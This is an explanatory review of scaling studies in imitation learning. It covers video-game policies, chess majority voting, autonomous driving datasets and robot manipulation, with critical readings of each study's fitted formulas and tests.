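In 2022, OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) project trained a Minecraft policy on online video that lacked the button presses. According to *Pixels to Play* (2025), the researchers first trained an "inverse dynamics model", which infers the player's actions from changes in the picture, on a smaller set of recordings that included the actions. They used this model to label 70,000 hours of online video, all from Minecraft, then trained a policy on the labelled video by ordinary behaviour cloning.

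In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used videos that require less guesswork about the player's actions. Some players show a picture of their controller in a corner of the video with the pressed buttons lit up, a practice that began among people competing to finish games quickly. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such video and trained a network to read the controller. It identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames but was less precise about the joysticks. The researchers hid the controller from the policy so that it couldn't read the actions off the screen. They also discarded stretches where the player did little, because a policy trained on everything learned to do nothing too often. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

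The resulting policy has about 500 million parameters and sees a single image at a time. Magne and colleagues tested it on 30 tasks in ten commercial games, with five attempts at each task. It completed some tasks in games of very different styles. It did about as well in games that generate new levels for every attempt as in games with fixed levels, so memorising levels cannot fully explain its success.

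The NitroGen paper also measured how much the large dataset helped with a new game. The researchers left a game out of the training data, then trained on a limited amount of data from that game, starting either from NitroGen or from scratch. Starting from NitroGen raised the completion rate by an average of 10% in one game and 25% in another. These are relative gains, so a 10% gain would raise a completion rate of 40% to 44%. In the second game, with 30 hours of data, the completion rate rose by 52% for combat tasks, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game. Data from other games therefore helped most with what games have in common. The comparison does not show how the gain changes with the size of the large dataset.

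Another approach is to pay people to play. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, recorded more than 8,300 hours of experienced players with every key press and mouse movement. They trained networks of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, called Pixels2Play, on between 6% and 100% of a 7,000-hour subset. For the largest, the loss on keyboard actions fitted

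L(D) = 1.111 + (17 / D)^0.2336

where D is the number of frames. Ten times the data removes about 42% of the loss above the floor of 1.111, and halving that part takes about 19 times the data.

They also tested how far the policies relied on the shortcut of repeating the last action. They replaced some of the images in a recording with images from other scenes of the same game, kept the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the policy's predictions changed. If a policy only continued its earlier actions, its predictions would barely change. Larger networks and more data made the predictions depend more on the images, except with the smallest dataset. This is good evidence that scale weakens one kind of causal confusion. But greater dependence on the images doesn't necessarily mean greater skill, because it kept growing even after further training had begun to make predictions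 on new recordings worse.

The evidence on actual play is weaker. In a hovercraft race built by the researchers, the four networks, from smallest to largest, averaged 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds a lap over three runs each. In a simple shooting game, the largest was clearly best. All four had trained on the full dataset, so these tests compare network sizes, not amounts of data. For commercial games, the researchers judged videos without knowing which network was playing, and preferred the largest. Each video was the best of three attempts at a section of about 90 seconds. The judges compared the networks only with one another, although Yue and colleagues describe the play as competitive with people's.

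Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, gave both models a harder test: playing the first level of the 1996 shooter Quake from the beginning, with two minutes to finish. NitroGen and the 150-million-parameter Pixels2Play each failed in all five attempts, though five attempts are too few to rule out a completion rate as high as 43%. On a scale of landmarks from 0 at the start to 14 at the exit, both had a median of 1. Malyshau's own policy, with about 11 million parameters trained on 475 hours of Quake alone, had medians of 5 and 6 in two sets of 20 attempts but also never finished the level. NitroGen played through an improvised controller-to-keyboard mapping that had no jump button. From a position saved 30 seconds into the level, Pixels2Play got as far as landmark 7, which suggests that much of its trouble was with the opening. The short sections in Yue and colleagues' test would partly hide such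 a weakness.

Malyshau also found that better prediction did not reliably mean better play. Training longer on the same examples raised the score for predicting held keys from 0.588 to 0.600, but in four trial games the policy never got further through the level and usually got less far. Giving the policy a more detailed view of each image reduced deaths from 33 to 17 in 40 games and raised kills from 60 to 77, but it still never finished the level.

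Sometimes the cause lies outside the policy. Early models from Yue and colleagues had strong open-loop scores but played badly. They were trained on compressed video but played from uncompressed game images. Two pieces of software also shrank the images slightly differently, a difference that was invisible to people but changed the policy's output.

### How a majority can beat its members

None of the policies described so far played better than its demonstrators. The simplest reason an imitator might outplay them is that different people make different mistakes.

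Suppose three chess players each independently find the better of two moves 60% of the time, and they decide by majority vote. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such players it is right about 75% of the time, and with enough of them it is almost always right.

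The calculation assumes that the players make their choices independently. If they all learned from the same book and always make the same choice, the majority of eleven is right 60% of the time, the same as a single player. Suppose instead that they follow the book in half of all positions and judge independently in the other half. The majority is then right 62.4% of the time with three players and about 68% with eleven, and it can't exceed 80% with any number of players, because voting can't correct the errors they all take from the book. If each player is right only 40% of the time in some kind of position, voting lowers accuracy, and the majority of eleven independent players is right about 25% of the time.

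Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, connected this arithmetic to imitation learning. Their title is their name for a model that performs better than the best of its demonstrators. Suppose k experts contribute equally to the data and expert i plays move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y | x). With unlimited data, a perfect imitator learns the average,

f(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y | x)

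If the imitator then picks moves at random with these probabilities, its expected reward in any test is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

The result changes with the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest choice. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Take three moves with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the first move rises to 66%, and at τ = 0.1 to more than 99%. Near zero the model almost always plays its likeliest move, which is the move most popular with the experts. Zhang and colleagues proved that sufficiently low temperatures beat the best expert if, and only if, always playing the most popular move does.

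They gave two cases where an imitator must beat the players it copied. In the first, a single expert knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one. The random moves are spread over many alternatives, so the best move remains the most popular. In the second, experts have different strengths. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of position, each with four possible moves, and each of two experts plays a different kind perfectly and the other at random. Each expert is right 62.5% of the time overall. Averaged over the two experts, the right move in every position has a probability of 62.5% and each wrong move 12.5%, so an imitator at low temperature, which picks the most probable move, is always right.

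### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They removed players rated above 1000 from one dataset, above 1300 from another and above 1500 from a third. The networks were trained to predict what came next in games written as text, and were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To estimate each network's rating, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

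At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1 they did not surpass their players, as the theory predicts. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the available points. The researchers did not test the first network against players rated 1000, and they based their ratings on games against Stockfish, so the 95% figure is only a guide to the size of the difference.

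The gain came mostly from a minority of positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched the one Stockfish ranked highest from 23% to 30%. One would expect this pattern if weak players usually play sensibly but each blunder in their own way, because a low temperature removes the blunders that few players share.

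The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not varied enough. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied least in this dataset and most in the one with the weakest players. They say that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player with added noise, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player with added noise. The mistakes that remain at the 1500 level may come from things that nearly everyone in the group fails to understand.

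That reading is plausible, but it rests on only three datasets. The variety measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. A network of this size, playing without a board, may also be limited to a rating near 1500 regardless of its training data, which would produce the same pattern.

Either way, the mechanism only removes errors. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have devised. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II, both used reinforcement learning in addition to imitating people.

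By the same reasoning, a driving policy that always takes the most common action should avoid many lapses of attention, because these happen to different drivers at different moments. But it would follow shared habits more consistently than the drivers themselves do. If 70% of drivers exceed the speed limit on some stretch of road, a policy that samples from their behaviour speeds there 70% of the time, and one that always chooses the majority's action speeds there every time.

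## Scaling experiments with human driving data

Driving has no built-in score, unlike a video game, and developers can't put a weak policy on public roads to count its crashes. Researchers therefore use open-loop tests, which measure how far the policy's predicted path lies from the human driver's, and closed-loop tests, in which the policy drives in a simulator. Large studies from Li Auto, NVIDIA and Waymo all found that open-loop error falls steadily with more training. Of the three, only Waymo found a similarly steady improvement in simulated driving.

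### Li Auto: 4 million demonstrations

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used about 4 million demonstrations, or 30,000 hours, of real driving. Most of the team worked at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Seven cameras and a laser scanner recorded the car's surroundings. A network used two seconds of these recordings, the route and the state of the traffic lights to predict where the driver would go over the next six seconds. The researchers trained the same network design on six amounts of data, from 10,000 demonstrations to the full 4 million, until each network stopped improving.

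On 1,300 test demonstrations, the open-loop error followed

Y = 0.6833 · X^(−0.188)

where X is the number of training demonstrations and Y is the average distance between predicted and actual positions, rescaled. Ten times the data removes about 35% of the error. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.188), or about 40 times the data. Starting from 4 million demonstrations, that means 160 million, or about 1.2 million hours. The formula has no floor, so if one exists, even this is optimistic.

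For the closed-loop test, the researchers rebuilt 100 recorded scenes in three dimensions so that the simulator could show the policy what its cameras would see after each move. They scored the policy on safety, comfort, obedience to traffic rules, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation kept improving with more data, while the score for traffic rules rose unevenly. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that small errors in the path eventually stop mattering for safety in most scenes. A car with a metre to spare on each side is hardly safer when it is 10 centimetres off its path than when it is 20 centimetres off. They acknowledge that the two tests used different conditions, which may explain part of the difference in results.

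The mix of data mattered a great deal. The team sorted the demonstrations into 23 scenario types and picked two that the policy handled badly. Keeping the total at 2 million, they raised the number of examples of one type, a lane change near a side road, from 4,972 to 21,836. Open-loop error on that type fell by 33%. Increasing the examples of the other type, joining a fast main road from a side road, from 643 to 2,569 cut its error by about a quarter. The general formula predicts that achieving a 33% reduction by collecting more of every type would take about eight times the data. That is nearly 15 million extra demonstrations, close to a thousand times the 17,000 extra lane-change examples. The comparison is rough because the formula describes an average over all types.

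Zheng and colleagues also removed two types from training: steering around an obstacle at highway speed, and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations of the other 21 types, the policy's error was larger on the missing types than on similar types it had trained on. The gap narrowed quickly with 700,000 and 2 million demonstrations, and the policy ended up predicting the highway manoeuvre better than the comparison types. The researchers attribute this to the policy combining fast driving, learned from some demonstrations, with slow steering around obstacles, learned from others. This is a real zero-shot result, but the test was open-loop, so the policy never had to get past the obstacle itself. Three dataset sizes are also too few to tell whether the ability developed suddenly or gradually.

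### NVIDIA: the price of a 5% improvement

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, doubled their data nine times, from 16 to 8,192 hours, using recordings from more than ten countries. Their main policy had 18.4 million parameters. Its inputs were images from one front camera, the car's current speed and acceleration, and an instruction such as "turn". The researchers left out earlier images and positions so that the network could not simply continue the car's past motion. The policy predicted a single path for the next three seconds, and they tested it on drives from places that did not appear in training.

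The error here is the distance between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds, scaled so that the worst result is 1. It followed

E(x) = 0.543 + 1.358 · x^(−0.396)

where x is the number of hours. The exponent is about twice Li Auto's, which sounds like good news, but it applies only to the part of the error above the floor of 0.543. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.581, so more data of the same kind could remove at most 6.6% of the remaining error.

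| Reduction in error from its level at 8,192 hours | Extra driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |
| 50% | no amount is enough |

The first three rows are the paper's own estimates, and the 5% gain would take 31 years of non-stop driving. The last row follows from the formula, since half of 0.581 is 0.291, well below the floor. The exponent describes only the part of the error above the floor, so 5.8 times the data halves that part and lowers the total error by about 3%.

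Even these estimates may be too optimistic. When Naumann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours.

This floor is specific to the smaller network, however. A version with 31.5 million parameters matched the smaller network's best result after only about 3,000 hours of driving data. The amount of data needed for a 5% gain therefore depends on the model as much as on the driving task, and a company that had kept the small network would have collected far more data than it needed.

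The policies were also tested in simulation, on two highway scenarios with very little traffic, by measuring the average distance driven before the car left the road. This distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre, even though open-loop error, according to the fitted formula, fell by another 16% between 256 and 8,192 hours. At 100 km/h, one kilometre takes 36 seconds, so the policies still drove very poorly when they stopped improving. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to compounding error. Simulated images also differ from real ones, but altering the training images to reduce the difference did not raise the plateau, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path.

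### Waymo: 447,000 hours

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, had more than 50 times as much data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by the company's safety drivers, excluding any stretches where the car drove itself. A separate system supplied the networks with the positions of road users, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights over the past five seconds, rather than camera images. The networks used these to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once, choosing each movement from a fixed set of small displacements.

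The team trained 84 networks, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, at seven computing budgets. With C for computing power, N for parameters and D for examples, the best balance was

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

so ten times the computing power calls for a network about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times the examples. This is close to the NetHack result of 0.61 and 0.39. At the same budget, though, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a network has to see a great deal of it to learn the less common manoeuvres. Small networks are convenient in a car, which has to do its computing on board and without delay.

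To find a cheaper source of data, Waymo researchers also trained networks only on the movements of other road users, then tested them on the Waymo car. Ten miles of observing another vehicle were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by a safety driver. The same sensor-equipped cars recorded all the data, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

Before the closed-loop test, each network received brief extra training in following a route. It then drove through 30-second simulated scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. Some of the other road users replayed recordings, and others were learned policies that could react. Ten times a second, the policy sampled 128 possible paths and began to follow one that was close to the rest, much like the majority vote among chess players, but with an adjustable preference for making progress. A scene counted as a failure if the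 policy caused a collision or travelled much more or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures kept falling as computing power grew.

Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, takes this as a sign that more data and computing can improve real-world driving. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it took place entirely in simulation. The larger runs also had bigger networks as well as more data, so the contribution of data alone is unknown. The failure count combines collisions with driving too boldly or too timidly, so it could fall without any change in collisions. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for simulated driving.

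### Why simulated driving can stop improving

Most recorded driving is routine. In NVIDIA's data, 91.8% was lane keeping. Li Auto had only 643 examples of joining a fast road from a side road among 2 million demonstrations, so random collection would have needed about 8 million demonstrations to reach 2,569 examples. Average error also barely reflects rare cases. If one scene in a thousand is dangerous and its error is five times the average, removing that error lowers the average by only half a percent.

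Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied how more training data changes a driving network's internal activity. They trained the network to imitate drivers in nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset, and its driving in simulation levelled off at around 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the future positions of nearby vehicles from the network's activity. With more data, the network became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions the position of the dangerous vehicle still appeared in its activity too late. The policy drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, even though this should have made driving easier, which suggests that it had been using traffic as a cue in ways unrelated to avoiding it. Correcting a mistaken prediction inside the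 network often made its planned path safer, so at least some of the failures come from detecting danger too late rather than from an inability to respond to it.

Averaging is another possible cause. A model trained to minimise squared error can predict an action between two safe manoeuvres, as in the example of the obstacle that drivers pass on either side. More data makes the estimate of this average more precise but does not make the action safer.

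In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics tested this by comparing a policy that gives one answer with a diffusion policy, which can represent several. Both learned from a rule-based program in the CARLA driving simulator, not from a person. With little data, the single-answer policy did slightly better. After about 8,000 training scenes it improved more slowly, while the diffusion policy kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset and completed 72.7% of 220 test routes.

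The larger studies fit this pattern fairly well.

| Study | Policy's output | Simulated driving as training grew |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Path learned by averaging | Safety gains slowed from 200,000–700,000 demonstrations |
| Naumann and colleagues | One path | Levelled off after 256 hours |
| Holtz and colleagues | One path and speed | Slowed after about 8,000 scenes |
| Holtz and colleagues | Samples from several options | Kept improving |
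| Baniodeh and colleagues | Samples from several options | Kept improving |

Only the comparison by Holtz and colleagues isolates the effect of output type. Waymo's study also differs from the Li Auto and NVIDIA studies in that it used far more data, used no camera images, and enlarged its networks as the dataset grew.

A policy can also represent several options without diffusion, by choosing its path one piece at a time. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology company Yinwang trained policies on up to 70 million frames. A close relative of diffusion often did best on small datasets, but the simpler piece-by-piece policy overtook it at the largest scale. Added data also helped more when the network had to predict future images as well as actions. This agrees with the explanation from the Bleeding Edge experiments that actions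 alone give a large network very little feedback per example.

Extra detail in a policy's input can also worsen its performance. Holtz and colleagues found that their policies learned false cues from irrelevant parts of the scene. Compressing the internal map of the surroundings and cropping its outer edges raised the success rate from 36% to 57%. The open-loop error barely fell, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres, so a team relying on that measure would have seen little reason to make these changes.

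Open-loop training can make a policy more dangerous. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), further open-loop training of the AutoVLA model raised its pedestrian collision rate in simulation from 35.6% to 74.9%. Closed-loop training then reduced the rate to 12.3%.

### Adding the recoveries that drivers never recorded

If human recordings lack recoveries, a simulator can supply them. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept a fixed set of about 100,000 real scenes and added simulated ones in which the car had strayed from the human's path by up to 2 metres sideways or 20 metres along the road. The simulator rendered the camera views from these new positions, and the surrounding traffic reacted to them. This is Pomerleau's shifted-image technique on a far larger scale.

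No human had driven from these positions, so the researchers used two methods to generate the correct actions. The first searched the human recordings for a path that led back towards the original drive, and produced 147,000 scenes. The second used a rule-based planning program that had access to the exact position of everything in the scene, and produced 237,000.

They tested three kinds of policy on a benchmark of difficult scenes. The benchmark gives points for progress, comfort and keeping in lane, and applies penalties for offences such as collisions and leaving the road. The single-answer policy's score rose from 24.4 to 30.2, the diffusion policy's from 27.5 to 32.6, and that of the stronger of two policies that rate a list of candidate paths from 41.9 to 48.0. As the simulated data grew, the single-answer policy stopped improving and began to get worse once there was as much simulated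 data as real, while the diffusion policy improved almost linearly. The averaging problem and its remedy therefore both appeared again, now with real camera images in the training data.

Paths from the planning program usually improved the policies more than paths that led back to the human recordings, which also stopped helping sooner because they kept returning to the same few routes. The best policy learned from the simulated scenes only through the scores that the benchmark's rules gave its candidate paths. Since the gains did not come from human driving alone, they are weak evidence of what more human driving would have achieved. Many of the difficult test scenes were also rendered with the same technique as the added training data, which may have contributed to the gains. On a broader benchmark of real scenes, the gains were smaller, at most 2.9 points, and the best policy scored 85.9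 against 90.3 for the human drivers.

*DriveZero* (2026) uses no human demonstrations as training targets. Adding SimScale's scenes raised its score on the difficult benchmark by 5.6 points to 57.1, higher than any policy that Tian and colleagues trained.

*OpenLongTail* (2026) added rare events directly to the training data. Before this further training, NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo R1 collided in 58.8% of simulated rare events. After training on extra data that included such events, three versions of the model collided in 0% to 11.1%. The drop is large, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only about 18 events.

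### From simulated failures to crashes per mile

None of these studies measured how often a car crashes on the road, and their simulated tests are far too small to estimate it. If a policy gets through 100 scenes without a collision, its collision rate in such scenes could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers also deliberately choose scenes that are harder than ordinary driving, so a failure rate per scene does not convert directly into a rate per mile.

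Waymo's policies had to match the progress of a professional safety driver, so a policy that slowed down much more than the driver would fail the scene even if slowing down was wise. A falling failure count therefore means that the policy drives more like a professional, but it can't show that the policy has become safer than one.

To get from simulation to crashes per mile, a developer would need

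crashes per mile = Σ fᵢ · pᵢ

where fᵢ is how often a car meets situation i per mile, and pᵢ is the chance that the policy crashes in it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 10,000 miles, and the policy hits 1% of them. That alone is one crash per million miles. If a larger dataset halves pᵢ, it prevents one crash every two million miles, an improvement that a test set of 100 scenes would almost certainly miss. The scaling studies report neither the frequencies nor the crash probabilities for a full range of situations, and a situation that nobody thought to simulate is missing from the sum altogether.

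## Scaling experiments with robot arms and hands

A robot arm that drops a bottle does little damage, so researchers can test weak policies in the real world and count their failures, which they can't responsibly do with cars. The main limit is labour, because someone has to put the bottle back after every attempt. Several of the best-known curves in this field use between 40 and 120 attempts per point.

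### Variety and volume

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines what data a robot needs to do a single task with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places. The team collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 real-world trials. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, so they could work in any room without bringing a robot. In one task, the robot had to pour water from a bottle into a mug and set the bottle on a coaster. Another was to put a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward.

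For each task, the researchers recorded about 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place, then with one object in each of 32 places, then with each of 32 pairs (a different object in every place). They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects, places or pairs and tested each policy 40 times, always with objects or places missing from its training data. Testers gave up to three points for each step of the task. They switched at random between policies trained on different amounts of data, to reduce the influence of their expectations on the scores.

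With X as the number of object–place pairs, the gap between the average score and a perfect score of 1 was roughly

gap = 1.07 · X^(−0.58) for pouring

gap = 1.26 · X^(−0.68) for the mouse

so about three times as many pairs halve the gap. By the second formula, a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, a forecast that Lin and colleagues did not test.

Extra demonstrations with the same pairs soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 pairs, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32, or about 50 per pair in each case. More than half of the 120 recordings of each pair therefore added almost nothing.

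Fifty demonstrations with a blue bottle in one kitchen cover most of the ways to pick up that bottle there, but they don't show whether the colour of the bottle or the window behind it matters. To learn that, a policy needs data from a second kitchen with a green bottle rather than another recording from the first. In the theorems, n is the number of independent draws from the conditions in which the policy must work. If it has to work in any kitchen, 120 demonstrations from one kitchen are much closer to one draw than to 120.

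One experiment shows this with the amount of data held almost constant. With 16 objects spread over 4 places, the policy scored 0.52 at pouring and 0.55 with the mouse. With 16 objects in 16 places, one in each, it scored 0.74 and 0.70.

Lin and colleagues then tested their recommendation of 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each on folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon. In eight new places, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts with towels and 90% with chargers, compared with 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse. This is impressive for an afternoon of data collection, but with 40 trials per task, an observed 90% is compatible with a true rate from 77% to 96%. The policy also relied on a vision network already trained on a large collection of images. A pouring policy whose vision network was trained only on the demonstrations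 scored 0.03 instead of 0.90.

*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 76 policies and two other tasks. A box drawn around the target object guided the robot. Halving the number of demonstrations clearly hurt a policy that threw away rubbish when there were 4 training objects, but made almost no difference when there were 16. The paper argues for a curve that levels off instead of Lin and colleagues' power law.

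Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, used a much larger collection, with more than a million demonstrations from one type of two-armed robot. They trained each policy first on part of the collection (pre-training) and then on four test tasks (fine-tuning). They compared three pre-training sets, each containing a tenth of the data. Pre-training on data from only a few scenes led to an average score of 0.33, and pre-training on the tasks most similar to the tests led to 0.36. Pre-training on a random tenth of every task led to 0.46, even though this set had fewer recordings of the skills in the tests than the set of similar tasks (59% against 71%).

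More data with the same mix of tasks raised the score from 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations to 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. The fitted gap was 1.24 · x^(−0.08), where x is the number of demonstrations. Halving the gap from its level at a million demonstrations would take about 5,800 times the data, or nearly 6 billion demonstrations. The two exponents are not directly comparable, because the tests differed from Lin and colleagues' in several ways. But counting recordings instead of new places and objects probably explains much of the difference between the exponents.

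### Twenty thousand hours of human hands

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA, trained policies on up to 20,854 hours of egocentric video filmed in homes, shops, workshops and factories. Software estimated the positions of the wrist and other points on each hand, then converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The policies learned to predict these movements, then trained on robot demonstrations for each of five tasks: rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. Most tasks had 100 demonstrations, and the easiest had 20.

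The researchers compared 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They measured the validation loss, which here is the average squared error on human recordings kept out of training, and fitted

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but at 20,000 hours the formula would then give −0.006, and a squared error can't be negative. It gives sensible values if D is in thousands of hours, which is presumably what the researchers meant:

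- at 1,000 hours, L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(1) = 0.024
- at 20,000 hours, L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(20) = 0.015

Using twenty times as much video therefore removes a little over a third of the error. Each doubling lowers the loss by about 0.002, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helped as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 but took ten times as much additional video. The paper reports no evidence of diminishing returns, which is fair if returns are measured per doubling, but each additional hour helps less than the one before. The line would reach zero loss at about 3 million hours, so it has to flatten before then.

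On the real robot, the average completion score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 over the same range. Zheng, Niu and colleagues conclude from the correlation between loss and score that the loss predicts robot performance. But they tested only five data sizes, and two quantities that both change steadily with data will always correlate strongly. The comparison doesn't show that the loss could be used to pick the better of two policies trained on the same number of hours. Lin and colleagues found that squared error on held-out recordings often did not track real performance.

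The human video supplements robot data but does not replace it. In a separate test, the policy trained on one robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 human ones. It succeeded 88% of the time if it had first trained on both the large video collection and 54 hours of human and robot recordings from matching scenes. Without either of these, it failed.

Several other projects have found similar trends. *HumanScale* (2026) reports that prediction error on robot tasks fell steadily as human video grew from 100 to 5,000 hours. In *UniWAM* (2026), validation loss also fell with the logarithm of the hours, although human video helped only from about 1,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports much larger gains in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones. In familiar scenes, one version of its system improved from 71% to 80% and another stayed flat. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), policies trained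 on up to about 5,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers began to get worse on new recordings during training, while those trained on 10,000 and 20,000 hours kept improving.

More video doesn't help if the labels are poor. In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 hours of human video, using estimated hand movements as labels. The robot's success rate rose at first, then fell to 55% at 5,000 hours, the same as with no human video. With labels from a network that had learned its own compact description of how each frame changes into the next, success rose from 63% to 80% and then 85%. The researchers suspect that the hand-tracking software produced plausible but wrong movements when the camera shook or something hid the hand. Each figure comes from 60 trials, so the drop could be smaller than it looks, but chance is unlikely to explain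 the 30-point difference between the two sets of labels at 5,000 hours.

### The cost of precision

A robot can pour water into a mug even if its aim is a centimetre off. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a task allows less error. In simulation, a robot arm had to push a square peg into a square hole, and the researchers varied the clearance from 10 to 4 millimetres. The training data contained only successful demonstrations by a program that knew the exact position of every object.

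At each clearance, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. With 10 millimetres to spare, 2.6 times the data halved the failures. With 4 millimetres, it took 38 times the data. Xu and colleagues combined these results in a formula for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a given success rate:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

Here P is the clearance, m and n are fitted numbers, and c is a limit that the system can't reach with any amount of data. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but its two tables of fitted values agree with each other only if the base is 2. On that reading, the formula gives:

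| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations far beyond any dataset in the experiment and are useful mainly as a warning. Between 10 and 4 millimetres, the data needed rises 17-fold for a robot that works half the time and more than 12,000-fold for one that works nine times in ten.

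The limit c depends on the whole system. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, and changing the demonstrator lowered it to 1.27. The original demonstrator, a program, made two small corrections at the entrance to the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres. Its replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers discarded its failures. Its successful demonstrations were easier to copy because the original program's corrections had taught the policy to do different things in situations that looked the same.

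Recorded corrections are a remedy for compounding error, but here they also made the demonstrations ambiguous. The result comes from one simulated task with a scripted demonstrator, and Xu and colleagues haven't yet tested their law on a physical robot or with human demonstrations.

### What a demonstration is worth

Human demonstrators differ in skill and speed. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared how many demonstrations from experienced and from inexperienced operators a policy needs to reach the same success rate. They used existing recordings of two simulated tasks, placing a square nut on a rod and moving a can between bins, from two operators of each kind. They trained nearly a thousand policies on 10 to 100 demonstrations each.

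With the usual limit of 25 seconds on the nut task, 1.55 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair were as useful as one from the experienced pair. With a limit of 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. The inexperienced operators were slow, and so were the policies trained on their demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, these policies succeeded in 35% of attempts within 25 seconds and 52% within 100. Policies trained on the experienced pair's demonstrations improved only from 55% to 57%. Most of the apparent difference in quality on this task was therefore a difference in speed. This was not the case on the can task, where the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61.

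Mixing the two groups' demonstrations made them less effective. If each demonstration kept the value it had in its own group, a half-and-half set for the nut task would need 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.55) = 1.22 times as many demonstrations as a set from the experienced pair alone. The mixed set needed 13% more than that at every time limit. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, it achieved 47% success, compared with 52% for the inexperienced pair's demonstrations alone.

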